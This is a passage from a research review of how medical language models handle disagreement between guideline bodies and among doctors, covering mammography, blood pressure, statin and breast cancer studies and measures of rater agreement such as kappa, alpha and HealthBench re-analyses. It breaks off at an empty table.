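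These rates probably understate how well models could disclose disagreement, because a patient doesn't need a guideline's exact title. For the 43-year-old woman, "the USPSTF recommends" would be enough. The models also date from April 2024 to August 2025 and had to answer from memory, whereas a chatbot with web search can look up a guideline. The uneven recall still matters, because a model with good recall of American and British sources and poor recall of others may leave out the position of another country's guideline body, or repeat its advice without saying whose it is.

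In a second task, Tan and colleagues cut each conversation off before the doctor's advice and let the model reply. Between 21.8 and 63.2 percent of replies included the guideline's recommendation. The scoring compared each reply with only one guideline, so some of the failures could be replies that followed another qualified body.

### Which country's advice models follow

Google researchers ran the closest test of national defaults in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). They compared the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, on 82 topics and turned the differences into 731 patient cases, with separate marking criteria for each edition. The differences included first-choice drugs, dose limits, diagnostic thresholds and reasons to operate. A grader model marked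 each answer on a four-point scale, and only the top mark counted as following the guidance.

Google's Gemini models scored lower on the international versions. Web search narrowed the gap, raising the international scores by 4.2 percentage points, but the models scored much higher when the researchers gave them the matching guidance.

The most likely explanation is that the models tend to give American advice when they have no other information to guide them. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that models trained mostly on American medical text may do this. But the international criteria may also have been harder to meet, and the International edition blends American, British, European and other guidelines. The result therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot would give a patient in Manchester NICE's advice, and it covers only one company's models.

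The language of a question can also affect the advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a model whose advice on emergency care changed with the language of the prompt, apparently because it inferred the patient's country. Stating the country in the prompt corrected this. The paper recommends that a system ask where the patient is when it does not know. The test concerned how urgently someone should seek care. It did not compare the model's advice with that of doctors in each country, so it could not establish which advice was right. If models also infer the country from the language when choosing between guidelines, English speakers outside the United States could be at a disadvantage, because their language does not distinguish them from Americans.

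A developer can also build a national default into the scoring. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of medical models, includes a criterion that ranks Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian and pan-Asian ones, with European and American guidelines further down. This is a sensible default for patients in China. A model that uses a lower-ranked source must state its reason and the limits on applying that source, which encourages some openness about where advice comes from. But the criterion does not reward a model for telling the patient that a lower-ranked body disagrees with a Chinese one.

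Comparisons between countries also miss disagreements within one country, such as the one between the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians. None of these studies recorded which body a model follows when two in the same country disagree.

Direct tests of language models on blood-pressure targets and statin thresholds are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from Johnson and Gaissmaier. The models they tested matched the USPSTF on 73.5 percent of questions about heart and blood vessel disease in 2026, up from 59.3 percent in 2025. These figures do not show whether the remaining answers followed the American heart societies, followed another country's guidelines or were vague.

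Blood pressure targets would make it easy to test whether a model defaults to one country's guidelines. A researcher could ask what target a 55-year-old man on blood pressure drugs should aim for, first without a location, then with him living in Ohio, and then in Manchester, England. The American heart societies would set the target below 130/80, and NICE below 140/90. The answers would show which target the model gives when no location is stated, whether the location changes it, and whether the model mentions that other bodies disagree.

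### Systems that retrieve both sides

Some developers have built systems that look for disagreements before the model writes its answer. ARCagent, Chen's question-answering system for ME/CFS, combines an existing model, Grok-4.20, with a store of 1,706 passages from ten sources and a list of four disputed topics: graded exercise, CBT, diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness.

The system compares each question with a list of phrases for each dispute. The phrases include everyday wording, so "Can I exercise with ME/CFS?" matches the dispute over graded exercise. If a phrase matches, the system checks whether the retrieved passages come from sources on opposite sides. If they do, it instructs the model to present both positions and name who holds them. If the passages agree, it tells the model there is a consensus. If no phrase matches, it moves the disputed passages down the ranking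 so that the model does not mention a dispute unprompted.

In Chen's checks, the system raised no false disputes on questions about sleep or about pacing, in which patients limit activity to the energy they have. It was this precise because people list in advance what is disputed. If their list includes a question that experts currently agree on, or omits one they dispute, the system will repeat the mistake in every answer on that topic.

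On questions about guideline conflict, ARCagent scored 92.5 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for Grok-4.20 alone and 90.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best ordinary model. A version that used retrieval without the adjustments for conflict scored 86.2 percent, slightly worse than Grok without retrieval. Each score is the share of expected points that an answer covered, as judged by a small grader model.

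There are two reasons to doubt that these scores measure disclosure well. First, removing the German assessment, which is one side of the main treatment dispute, lowered the conflict score by only 1.8 points. Grok may have been able to state the German position without the assessment, but an answer might also leave out one side and still cover most of the expected points. Second, three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 questions and answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave Grok alone 94.1 percent and ARCagent 93.6 percent overall, so their ratings did not show the advantage that ARCagent had in the grader model's scores.

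Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes a similar problem in an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant, a research prototype that runs offline on an Android device, searches 87 guideline documents and gives a small language model the three most relevant passages. Ren reviewed answers that graders had marked as unfaithful to their sources and found 16 cases in which the passages themselves conflicted. In one source, a woman should repeat emergency contraception if she vomits within three hours, while the WHO's limit is two hours. One WHO document puts the start of active labour at a cervical opening of 4 cm, and another puts it at 5 cm.

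When two passages conflict, a grader can fault the model whichever one it follows, because the answer will contradict the other. The 16 cases were found only because a grader had marked the answers as errors, so the documents may contain more conflicts that nobody has noticed.

Ren leaves open what the assistant should do when sources conflict. It could prefer the local or most recent protocol, show both with their sources, or flag the conflict to the nurse-midwife. The best choice probably depends on the type of conflict. If the newer WHO document replaced the older one, the assistant should use it. The emergency contraception advice comes from two different publishers, so the assistant could not choose between them by date alone. If both positions are current, choosing the more recent one without mentioning the conflict would produce an ignoring answer.

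### Examples of each kind of answer

None of these studies counted how many answers reported, resolved or ignored the disagreement, so there is no good estimate of how common each kind is. But the individual answers that the researchers published or described include all three.

Kaul and Khurshid describe a clear case of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, ignoring disagreement between sources. The patient was in a prescribing cascade, in which doctors treat the side effects of one drug by prescribing more drugs. In its answer, OpenEvidence followed a guideline and raised the dose of furosemide, which removes excess fluid from the body. The answer gave no indication that newer guidelines and other sources might interpret the patient's laboratory results differently.

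An answer from Grok-4.20 without retrieval may be a second example. Asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise for ME/CFS, Grok answered that major guidelines do not, and cited NICE and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Chen writes that Grok treated graded exercise as an established approach, but the answer printed in the same paper plainly rejects it. Grok left out the German assessment, and citing the other two bodies did not disclose any disagreement because they agree with each other. But the German assessment is not a treatment recommendation, so Grok may have omitted only a dissenting reading of the evidence, not a conflicting guideline.

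ARCagent gave a resolving answer to the same question. It reported that NICE rejects graded exercise and that the German assessment found a low-certainty, short-term benefit from structured activity in some patients, then favoured pacing. It answered similarly for a doctor whose colleague had claimed there was evidence for CBT. It advised that the consensus documents do not support CBT as a primary treatment, and explained that the German institute had interpreted the same trial more favourably.

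On diagnosis, ARCagent came closer to a reporting answer. The question described a patient who had been ill for five months without cognitive symptoms. Two sets of criteria require cognitive impairment and a third does not. One of the two stricter sets also requires six months of illness. ARCagent set out these positions without choosing between them and recommended reassessing the patient at six months, which shows that a reporting answer can still give a doctor a next step.

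All of these answers, whether they report a dispute or resolve it, come from a system that had a list of the disputes in advance. No one has tested whether an ordinary chatbot would tell the 43-year-old woman about the American College of Physicians' position without prompting.

When there is no dispute to report, a good answer makes that clear. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's study, a simulated user asked about syphilis screening in pregnancy, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered yes in its first sentence. It gave the USPSTF's A grade and added that many other health organisations make similar recommendations. It also suggested talking to an obstetric provider, but mainly about local risk and how to interpret the tests. The USPSTF also recommends breastfeeding counselling, but when the pregnant woman asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about it, the answer described the possible benefits without indicating whether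 any medical body had taken a position.

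## Whether doctors agree on the correct treatment

Most tests of medical AI compare a model's answer with a treatment that someone has labelled correct. If qualified doctors would choose different treatments for the same patient, the label is the opinion of whoever wrote it. Several research teams have asked many doctors the same clinical questions, and the doctors agreed closely on some and split almost evenly on others.

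### American doctors on mammograms

*Physician Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations Following Guideline Changes* (Radhakrishnan, Nowak and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of American family doctors, internists and gynecologists conducted between May and September 2016. The researchers drew a random sample from the American Medical Association's list of physicians and received 871 completed surveys. MDedge's *Physicians favor ACOG mammography recommendations* puts the sample at 2,000 doctors, while *How Closely Are Doctors Following Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines?* puts it at 1,665, so the response rate was between 44 and 52 percent. The researchers asked doctors whether they routinely recommended mammograms to women with no family history of breast cancer, at what ages, and whose guidelines they trusted most.

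At the time, the USPSTF left the decision whether to have a mammogram to individual women throughout their forties. The American Cancer Society did so until 45, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended a mammogram every year from 40. The figures below come from Yee's *'Inexplicably,' doctors support breast screening at 40*.

| Guidelines the doctor trusted most | Share of doctors | Recommended screening at 40–44 | Recommended screening at 45–49 |
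|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | 26.0% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| American Cancer Society | 23.8% | 86.5% | 94.7% |
| USPSTF | 22.9% | 60.8% | 72.4% |
| All doctors surveyed | 100% | 81% | 88% |

The doctors' advice differed according to which organization's guidelines they trusted, but this does not show that the guidelines caused the difference. Some doctors may trust an organization because it already agrees with them. Specialty probably matters too. AJMC, a journal of managed care, reports that gynecologists were more likely than the other doctors to recommend screening to women in their forties.

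Doctors who trusted the same body still disagreed with one another. If 60.8 percent of the USPSTF's supporters recommended screening for women aged 40 to 44, two of them picked at random would give the same answer about 52 percent of the time (0.608² + 0.392²), compared with 50 percent if they had answered by tossing coins. Some of the 60.8 percent may have been closer to the USPSTF's advice than they appear, because the researchers did not ask whether doctors discussed the decision with the woman first.

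Deborah Grady and Rita Redberg, who wrote an editorial alongside the survey, considered the USPSTF's guidelines the best supported by evidence and wrote that doctors "inexplicably trusted other guidelines more". They did not accept that a large majority's support made early screening correct, and they suspected that the doctors who replied were not typical.

The survey is out of date as a guide to current opinion because it predates the USPSTF's 2024 recommendation to start screening at 40, which the American Academy of Family Physicians endorsed (Wilson, 2024, *AAFP Backs Updated USPSTF Breast Cancer Screening Guidance*). *Mammography Study Shows Over 20 Percent Increase in Screening for Women* (Hall, 2026) describes a rise in screening among women in their forties after the change. A doctor who trusts the USPSTF is probably more likely to recommend a mammogram at 42 today than in 2016.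 A repeat survey should also include the American College of Physicians, whose 2026 guidance for women in their forties resembles the USPSTF's old position.

AuntMinnie's *Docs lack consistency in breast cancer screening* describes a later survey of 728 physicians and medical students. Among the fully trained physicians, 87.7 percent recommended starting screening at 40, but more than half of all respondents felt uncomfortable with their knowledge of the screening recommendations. The researchers circulated the survey by email and social media, so it is weaker evidence about American doctors than the random sample from 2016.

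Doctors do not always order what they think is right. *Scrutinizing screening* (2018), a review of research on primary care doctors, describes a study in which 40 percent of physicians thought screening unnecessary for women in their forties. Of those, 62 percent, or about a quarter of all the physicians in the study, would order a mammogram if the patient asked for one. A developer who inferred doctors' opinions from medical records would count these physicians as supporters of screening.

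### Blood pressure and statins

Doctors who name different blood pressure targets may be thinking of different patients. In *National survey of blood pressure management practices in peritoneal dialysis* (2026), most kidney specialists chose systolic targets between 120 and 140, and their comments indicated that they adjust the target for a patient's age, frailty and other illnesses. Researchers have to describe a specific patient to find out whether doctors disagree about the same case.

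Streit, Verschoor and colleagues (2017), in *Variation in GP decisions on antihypertensive treatment in oldest-old and frail individuals*, asked general practitioners (GPs) in 29 countries whether they would start treatment in each of eight described patients. All the patients were over 80, had no symptoms and took no blood pressure drugs. They differed in systolic pressure, frailty and whether they had cardiovascular disease, such as a past heart attack or stroke. The table shows the share of GPs who would start a drug.

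| Patient over 80 | Not frail | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic 140, no cardiovascular disease | 17.3% | 18.2% |
| Systolic 140, cardiovascular disease | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Systolic 160, no cardiovascular disease | 85.4% | 75.6% |
| Systolic 160, cardiovascular disease | 96.8% | 84.9% |

The GPs nearly all agreed about a patient who was not frail and had both a blood pressure of 160 and cardiovascular disease. They split about two to one on patients with a blood pressure of 140 and cardiovascular disease. The share of GPs who would have started treatment also varied by country, averaging 34 percent in the Netherlands and 88 percent in Ukraine across the eight patients. The median response rate was only 26 percent, so the exact national figures are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to come only from who replied.

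Conflicting guidelines do not seem to explain why GPs disagree about treating frail patients. *Managing hypertension in frail oldest-old* (Roulet, Rozsnyai and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the same GPs' answers and found that those who used guidelines made much the same decisions as those who did not, whichever guideline they used. For a frail patient with a blood pressure of 160 and no cardiovascular disease, 80 percent of guideline users and 73 percent of non-users would have started a drug, a difference that could be due to chance. The three guidelines that GPs mentioned most often all left this decision to the doctor.

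Doctors can therefore disagree widely even when the guideline bodies do not. This is not a live disagreement by the definition used here, and a chatbot would have no opposing bodies to name. It could still tell a frail patient's daughter that the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor and that another doctor might well choose differently.

A single detail about the patient can turn an even split among doctors over statins into near-agreement. In *Patient Characteristics and General Practitioners’ Advice to Stop Statins in Oldest-Old Patients*, van der Ploeg, Streit and colleagues (2019) asked GPs in 30 countries whether they would advise patients over 80 to stop taking a statin. For an 82-year-old who was not frail and had no cardiovascular disease or side effects, 50 percent would have advised stopping. The figure was 5 percent for an otherwise similar patient with cardiovascular disease,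 and 82 percent for one who was frail but had no cardiovascular disease. A test question that leaves out the patient's cardiovascular history could therefore make doctors seem divided about a case on which they largely agree.

These patients are older than most of the people affected by the disputes over the 130 and 140 targets and the new American statin thresholds. There is less evidence on younger patients. In *The adoption of hypertension reference framework* (2018), 53.3 percent of primary care doctors in Hong Kong preferred a target below 130/80. Most of the Australian GPs interviewed for *Implementation of clinical hypertension guidelines and single pill combinations* (2026) used 140/90 as their usual target and kept 130/80 for patients at higher risk.

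Many of the Australian GPs were surprised to learn that international guidelines recommend lower targets more widely. Counting these GPs as opponents of 130/80 would overstate the disagreement, because a doctor who has not heard of a target cannot have rejected it. The critic in AAFP's *Letters to the Editor*, in contrast, objected to the American guideline because its panel included neither of the two main primary care organisations, and because the trials behind the lower targets measured blood pressure with a time-consuming routine that ordinary clinics do not follow.

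Doctors also disagree about the effects of statins. *Association of Primary Care Providers’ Beliefs of Statins for Primary Prevention* (Clough, Martin and colleagues, 2019) surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a North Carolina network, and 72 of 164 replied. Their median estimate was that a high-intensity statin cuts cardiovascular risk by 45 percent, but eight thought statins had no effect. Only 27.8 percent believed that statins cause diabetes, the harm that the American panel weighed against heart attacks and strokes when it set its 2026 threshold.

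These beliefs barely predicted what the respondents prescribed. Of 6,172 patients for whom the guideline then in force recommended a statin, 22.3 percent were prescribed a moderate- or high-intensity one over two years. Patients' preferences may be part of the reason, since 43 percent of respondents said that in at least half of cases these led them to prescribe a different dose from the one they wanted, or no statin. If a developer labelled answers by what usually happened in these clinics, "no statin" would be the correct answer for most people for whom the guideline recommended one.

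### How experts and models voted on breast cancer treatment

Primary care doctors may disagree because few of them have time to read the trials. Specialists on an expert panel should know the evidence better. Every two years, a panel of specialists at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference votes on treatment questions for which the evidence is weak or conflicting. *The 19th St. Gallen international breast cancer conference* (Morigi, 2026) reports that the 2025 conference in Vienna drew more than 3,100 participants.

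*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared the panel's votes with answers from four models, all of which newer models have since replaced. The researchers selected 81 multiple-choice questions, each with votes from 61 to 69 experts, and put them to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in August and September 2025. Each model answered each question once and had to choose an option, explain its reasoning and cite evidence published before March 2025.

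To compare questions with different numbers of options, the researchers calculated the strength of the experts' consensus:

consensus strength = (P − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k) × 100

P is the share of experts who chose the most popular option, and k is the number of options. The score is 0 when the experts divide evenly among the options and 100 when they all agree. If 60 percent choose the most popular of four options, the score is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 47 out of 100, because an even split would give each option 25 percent. With two options, the same 60 percent gives (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 20 out of 100.

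The score doesn't depend on how the other experts' votes are divided. On the four-option question, it is 47 whether the remaining 40 percent all backed one other treatment or split among three. A 40 percent minority that agrees on one alternative matters more to a patient than scattered votes, so anyone using this score to find disputed questions should also check the runner-up's share.

The models chose the experts' favourite on 54 to 64 percent of questions. On questions with at least three options, they chose one of the experts' top two options 77 to 89 percent of the time. How impressive these rates are depends on the number of options, because guessing would match the experts' favourite half the time on a two-option question.

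| Number of options | Models chose the experts' favourite | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 or more | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| All questions | 58.6% | 29.8% |

On two-option questions, the models did not clearly beat guessing. There were only 15 of these questions, and the margin of error ran from 5 points below chance to 33 points above it. The models' match rate was lowest on questions with five or more options, but it was still more than twice what guessing would achieve.

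The models' answers matched the experts' favourite answer less than half the time when consensus was weak, and 75 to 100 percent of the time when the experts were nearly unanimous. Each additional ten points of consensus strength raised the odds of a match by about half. Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that models mainly amplify the prevailing evidence and perform poorly when it is contested.

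However, a model exactly as good as a typical panel member would show much the same pattern. An expert picked at random matches the panel's favourite 60 percent of the time when 60 percent of the experts choose it, and 95 percent of the time when 95 percent do. The researchers compared the models with guessing but not with individual experts, so a match rate of 54 to 64 percent does not show that the models were worse than the people who voted. The four models also disagreed with each other, all choosing the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions.

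### Why the models differed from the experts

On 40 of the questions, no more than two of the four models chose the experts' favourite. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer oncologist, read the models' reasons on these questions and sorted the questions into three groups:

| Judgement of the models' reasoning | Questions | Share of all 81 | Share of the 40 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap or poor reasoning | 18 | 22% | 45% |
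| Defensible alternative | 14 | 17% | 35% |
| Sound insight | 8 | 10% | 20% |

By this count, the models had acceptable reasons on 22 of the 40 questions. Their answers differed from the experts' preferred answer on all 40, so scoring against that answer alone would have marked them all wrong.

Some of the gaps were serious. In one case, the models' answers were based on the assumption that an immunotherapy that helps when started before surgery also helps when started afterwards, although trials had already found that it does not. Nine of the 18 gaps concerned CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that stop cancer cells from dividing. In seven scenarios, no model cited a major trial of one of these drugs.

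For patients who had only isolated tumour cells left in the lymph nodes of the armpit, the models advised leaving out radiotherapy. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, gives the same advice. A grader would have marked this answer wrong using the St. Gallen vote but right using the American guideline.

These categories depend on the judgement of one person, Oseledchyk, who knew which answer the experts had chosen. In one of the eight insights, all four models had judged whether a patient qualified for a drug by the cancer's stage after initial treatment, while the drug trials had used the stage before it. Oseledchyk counted this as an insight because it raised a reasonable case for giving less treatment to a patient who had responded well, but another oncologist might have called it a misreading of the trials.

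### What "correct" can mean

A label can record the majority view, a defensible view, or the view that later evidence supports. A development team should state which one it uses, because an answer can be right by one of these standards but not another.

The majority view is the easiest to establish, since it only requires counting votes, but it depends on who votes. *Insights on postneoadjuvant treatment among patients with triple-negative breast cancer* (2026) compares several panels' votes on treatment for patients who still have cancer after their initial drugs. For those with an inherited BRCA mutation, 62 percent of the 2023 St. Gallen panel supported combining two particular drugs, while 53 percent of another international panel did. When the majority is only 53 percent, replacing a few panel members could change which view is the majority. A majority may also include doctors who have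 never considered the alternative, as the Australian interviews suggest.

A defensible view is one that a qualified expert could hold while describing the evidence accurately. A question can therefore have several correct answers, and scoring against a single reference answer will mark some of them wrong. In *Implementation of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Guidelines*, Mahato, Ganesh and colleagues (2021) reviewed the records of trainee doctors in New York whose patients had blood pressure readings above the 2017 American target but within the limits of an older guideline from 2014. They counted an assessment as accurate only if the doctor had noted that the reading was too high. Cardiology trainees did so for 29.1 percent of patients and internal medicine trainees for 10.3 percent. In the other cases, some trainees may have overlooked the reading and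 some may have been following the older guideline, but the records don't show which.

Someone has to decide which views are defensible. A reasonable minimum is that a view must be accurate about the evidence. This would exclude the models' advice on immunotherapy after surgery, which sounded plausible but did not account for trial results that were already available.

The view that later evidence supports is closest to what patients care about, but that evidence may take years to emerge, and a change in a guideline doesn't prove that it has. In 2024 the USPSTF adopted the position that most of the surveyed doctors had held in 2016, but no new trial had shown that the position was right. A later trial could also show that the best possible answer at the time was mistaken, so a grader should judge an answer on the evidence available when the model gave it.

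For the 43-year-old woman deciding about a mammogram, a majority label based on the 2016 survey would be "recommend screening". A label based on which views are defensible would accept either a mammogram now or a discussion first. A label based on later evidence would have to stay blank for now.

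## Whether raters agree on which answer is good

One doctor might be ready to book the 43-year-old woman's mammogram while another would want to talk it over with her first. Both could still agree that a chatbot's answer fairly describes the positions of the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians. If doctors can generally agree on this, a developer would get more consistent marks by asking raters about disclosure than by asking them about treatment. The closest evidence comes from two large 2026 studies, one of how doctors mark AI answers and one of how they judge the urgency of a patient's problem.

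### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers to which two raters give the same mark. But raters who guess will also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two doctors check 100 answers for disclosure. Each finds it in 50 answers, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would give 50 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. If disclosure is rare and each doctor finds it in only 5 answers, chance agreement rises to 90.5 percent, because both nearly always mark "no". If they then agree on 94 answers, kappa is only 0.37, even though they agree more often than in the first case.

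Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but works with any number of raters, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also drops when the marks hardly vary. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far different models had progressed in recognising a user's delusions. Alpha fell below zero for some models that never got past the first stage, although the raters agreed about these models more than any others.

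Researchers often measure agreement on scaled scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between raters. Averaging several raters' scores raises the ICC, so the ICC for one rater is not comparable with the ICC for a panel.

High agreement does not show that raters are right. Kaul and Khurshid show this with 5,105 examples that GPT-4.1 and pairs of clinicians had marked yes or no. The same marks could mean that the clinicians were right 87.6 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 66.2 percent of the time, or that GPT-4.1 was always right and the clinicians were right 78.5 percent of the time. When raters judge whether an answer discloses expert disagreement, a researcher can also check their marks against the published guidelines.

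### How physicians marked HealthBench answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, an AI's answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent. Physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35 percent. The resulting kappa is a little under 0.4.

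Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the marks by its source:

| Source | Share of variation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more answers than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| Unexplained | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular answer, how each physician read it, and inconsistency |

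The unexplained 81.8 percent includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers they agree on, such as when both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one. A rough calculation from the split rate suggests that disagreement makes up about 60 percent of the total variation.

A developer would gain little by replacing the harshest or most lenient markers. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose marking stood out, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being marked explained 15.8 percent of the variation in whether answers passed, but only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians split.

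Physicians had separately tagged some of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty involved. These tags allow a comparison that bears more directly on disclosure:

| Uncertainty in the question | Combinations | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed at almost the same rate on both groups, which suggests that open medical questions did not make answers harder to mark. They disagreed about twice as often when context was missing.

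The mammography question shows why this might happen. If a woman asks about mammograms without giving her age, one physician may want the chatbot to ask for it, while another may accept a general answer. If she says she is 43 and at average risk, the main remaining uncertainty is medical, and physicians can check whether the answer explains it. Test questions about guideline conflicts can avoid much of the disagreement over missing details by describing the patient fully.

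The result is encouraging, but it does not show that physicians can agree on which answer is good while disagreeing on the treatment, because nobody recorded which treatment these physicians preferred. Also, the tag for genuine medical uncertainty covers any unsettled medical question, such as an unclear diagnosis, not only guideline conflicts.

Most of the splits are one vote against one, because 94.1 percent of the combinations had only two raters. The data therefore cannot distinguish an evenly divided profession from one unusual opinion. At the upper end of the margin of error for medical uncertainty, physicians would split on about 16 percent of these combinations, compared with 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Differences in the criteria physicians applied to the tagged groups could also explain some of the gap between them.

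Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed least on the hedging criteria, which concern how answers handle uncertainty. The rate was 19.2 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for criteria about seeking context. This may not be separate evidence, because the three groups in the table above also average 19.2 percent, which suggests that both figures come from the same cases.

No physician marked the same combination twice, so some splits may reflect inconsistency in individual physicians' marks more than differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis 53 percent of the time. If physicians marking AI answers are similarly inconsistent, many splits would remain even with a perfect criterion.

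### Disagreement about urgency in AcuityBench

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 20 emergency physicians judge how soon patients needed care. Each case went to five of them, who independently chose one of four levels of urgency: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable.

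To measure disagreement, the researchers compared the ratings from every pair of physicians on a case. A gap of one level counted as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. A rating that covered two levels counted as agreeing with either. They called a case ambiguous if the average over all pairs was above 0.75.

For example, if three physicians say "within 48 hours" and two say "emergency department", six of the ten pairs are one level apart. The average is 0.6, so the case is not ambiguous. If four say "within 48 hours" and one says "stay at home", four pairs are two levels apart and the average is 1.6, so the case is ambiguous. An ambiguous case therefore needs two physicians at least two levels apart. In 70 of the 217 ambiguous cases, ratings ranged from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

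| Cases | Number | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All rated cases | 667 | 0.545 |
| Cases with enough agreement | 450 | 0.863 |
| Ambiguous cases | 217 | 0.041 |

An alpha of 0.041 means the physicians agreed barely more than they would by chance. However, the researchers had selected these cases because the physicians disagreed on them, so a low alpha was almost guaranteed. The alpha of 0.545 for all 667 cases better indicates how well emergency physicians agree on urgency.

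Linzmayer and colleagues also asked 12 models about each ambiguous case five times and compared the spread of their answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. Matching the physicians' spread would require moving a model's answers by an average of 0.82 to 0.96 levels, depending on the model. Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this distance to 0.74, but more than half of the pooled answers gave the same level in 91.2 percent of cases, compared with only 8.3 percent for the physicians' ratings. The pooled answers also leaned towards more urgent care by about a third of a level.

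In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models were similarly consistent on dilemmas about medical values, often making the same decision in all ten attempts even on cases that divided physicians. A developer therefore cannot find out how divided physicians are by asking a model the same question repeatedly. But these comparisons count only what a model chose, and a model could choose the same level every time while still telling the patient that physicians disagree.

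Linzmayer and colleagues then replaced one physician at a time with a model and measured the panel's agreement again. Alpha rose by up to 0.096. Because agreement was so low to begin with, this small increase is weak evidence that the model is a good substitute. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a different test of whether models can replace human raters, found that a model answering at random could begin to pass once agreement among the humans fell below 0.1.

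### One physician's review of 20 hard cases

The researchers also showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings for every ambiguous case. They asked it to choose one level and explain what the disagreement depended on. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of these cases. In all 20, the panel's ratings covered the full range and GPT-5.4 had changed its usual answer after seeing them.

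The reviewer first chose a level and wrote their own description of the uncertainty, then rated GPT-5.4's description from 1 to 5 without being told that an AI wrote it. The reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's choice of level in 10 of the 20 cases and with the panel's middle rating in 6. But the reviewer gave GPT-5.4's description at least a 4 in every case, and a 5 in 15 of them.

One patient had pupils of unequal size after a head injury. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 agreed that the decision depended on whether the difference was new. The reviewer would have sent the patient to the emergency department, while GPT-5.4 advised monitoring at home, but the reviewer still gave GPT-5.4's account full marks. In a case of possible contact with a bat, they agreed that the decision depended on whether skin contact was plausible, but GPT-5.4 recommended the emergency department and the reviewer would have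 kept the patient at home.

This is the clearest example of someone rejecting an AI's choice while approving its account of the uncertainty, but it comes from a single reviewer, so it cannot show whether two reviewers would have agreed. The reviewer also saw no deliberately poor accounts, so the high ratings could partly reflect generous marking. The subject was the urgency of care, and the reviewer judged whether GPT-5.4 had found the right clinical question, which is different from checking whether an answer accurately reports two medical bodies' positions.

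The head injury case also shows why a mark for disclosure cannot replace a mark for safety. A patient who follows well-explained advice to stay at home could still be seriously harmed.

A rater also needs to know whether the disagreement is real. In another test, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which all the physicians had agreed and gave GPT-5.4 invented ratings that made the physicians seem divided. GPT-5.4 chose the correct level of urgency in 32 of the 40 cases, but it chose a less urgent level in 6 of the 20 emergencies. The researchers thought the invented ratings had influenced some of its mistakes. A reviewer who saw only a plausible explanation might not notice that the physicians had agreed.

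### Agreement on different kinds of criterion

Several other studies report agreement separately for each criterion. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three clinical experts marked 108 answers about a cancer of the upper throat. In *MATRI* (2026), three professionals marked answers from a maternal health assistant. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) covers 288 replies about diabetes, half written by clinicians. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two clinicians' marks for emergency triage tools. *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI* compares six reviewers' marks for plans from 12 models.

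| Subject | Measure | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
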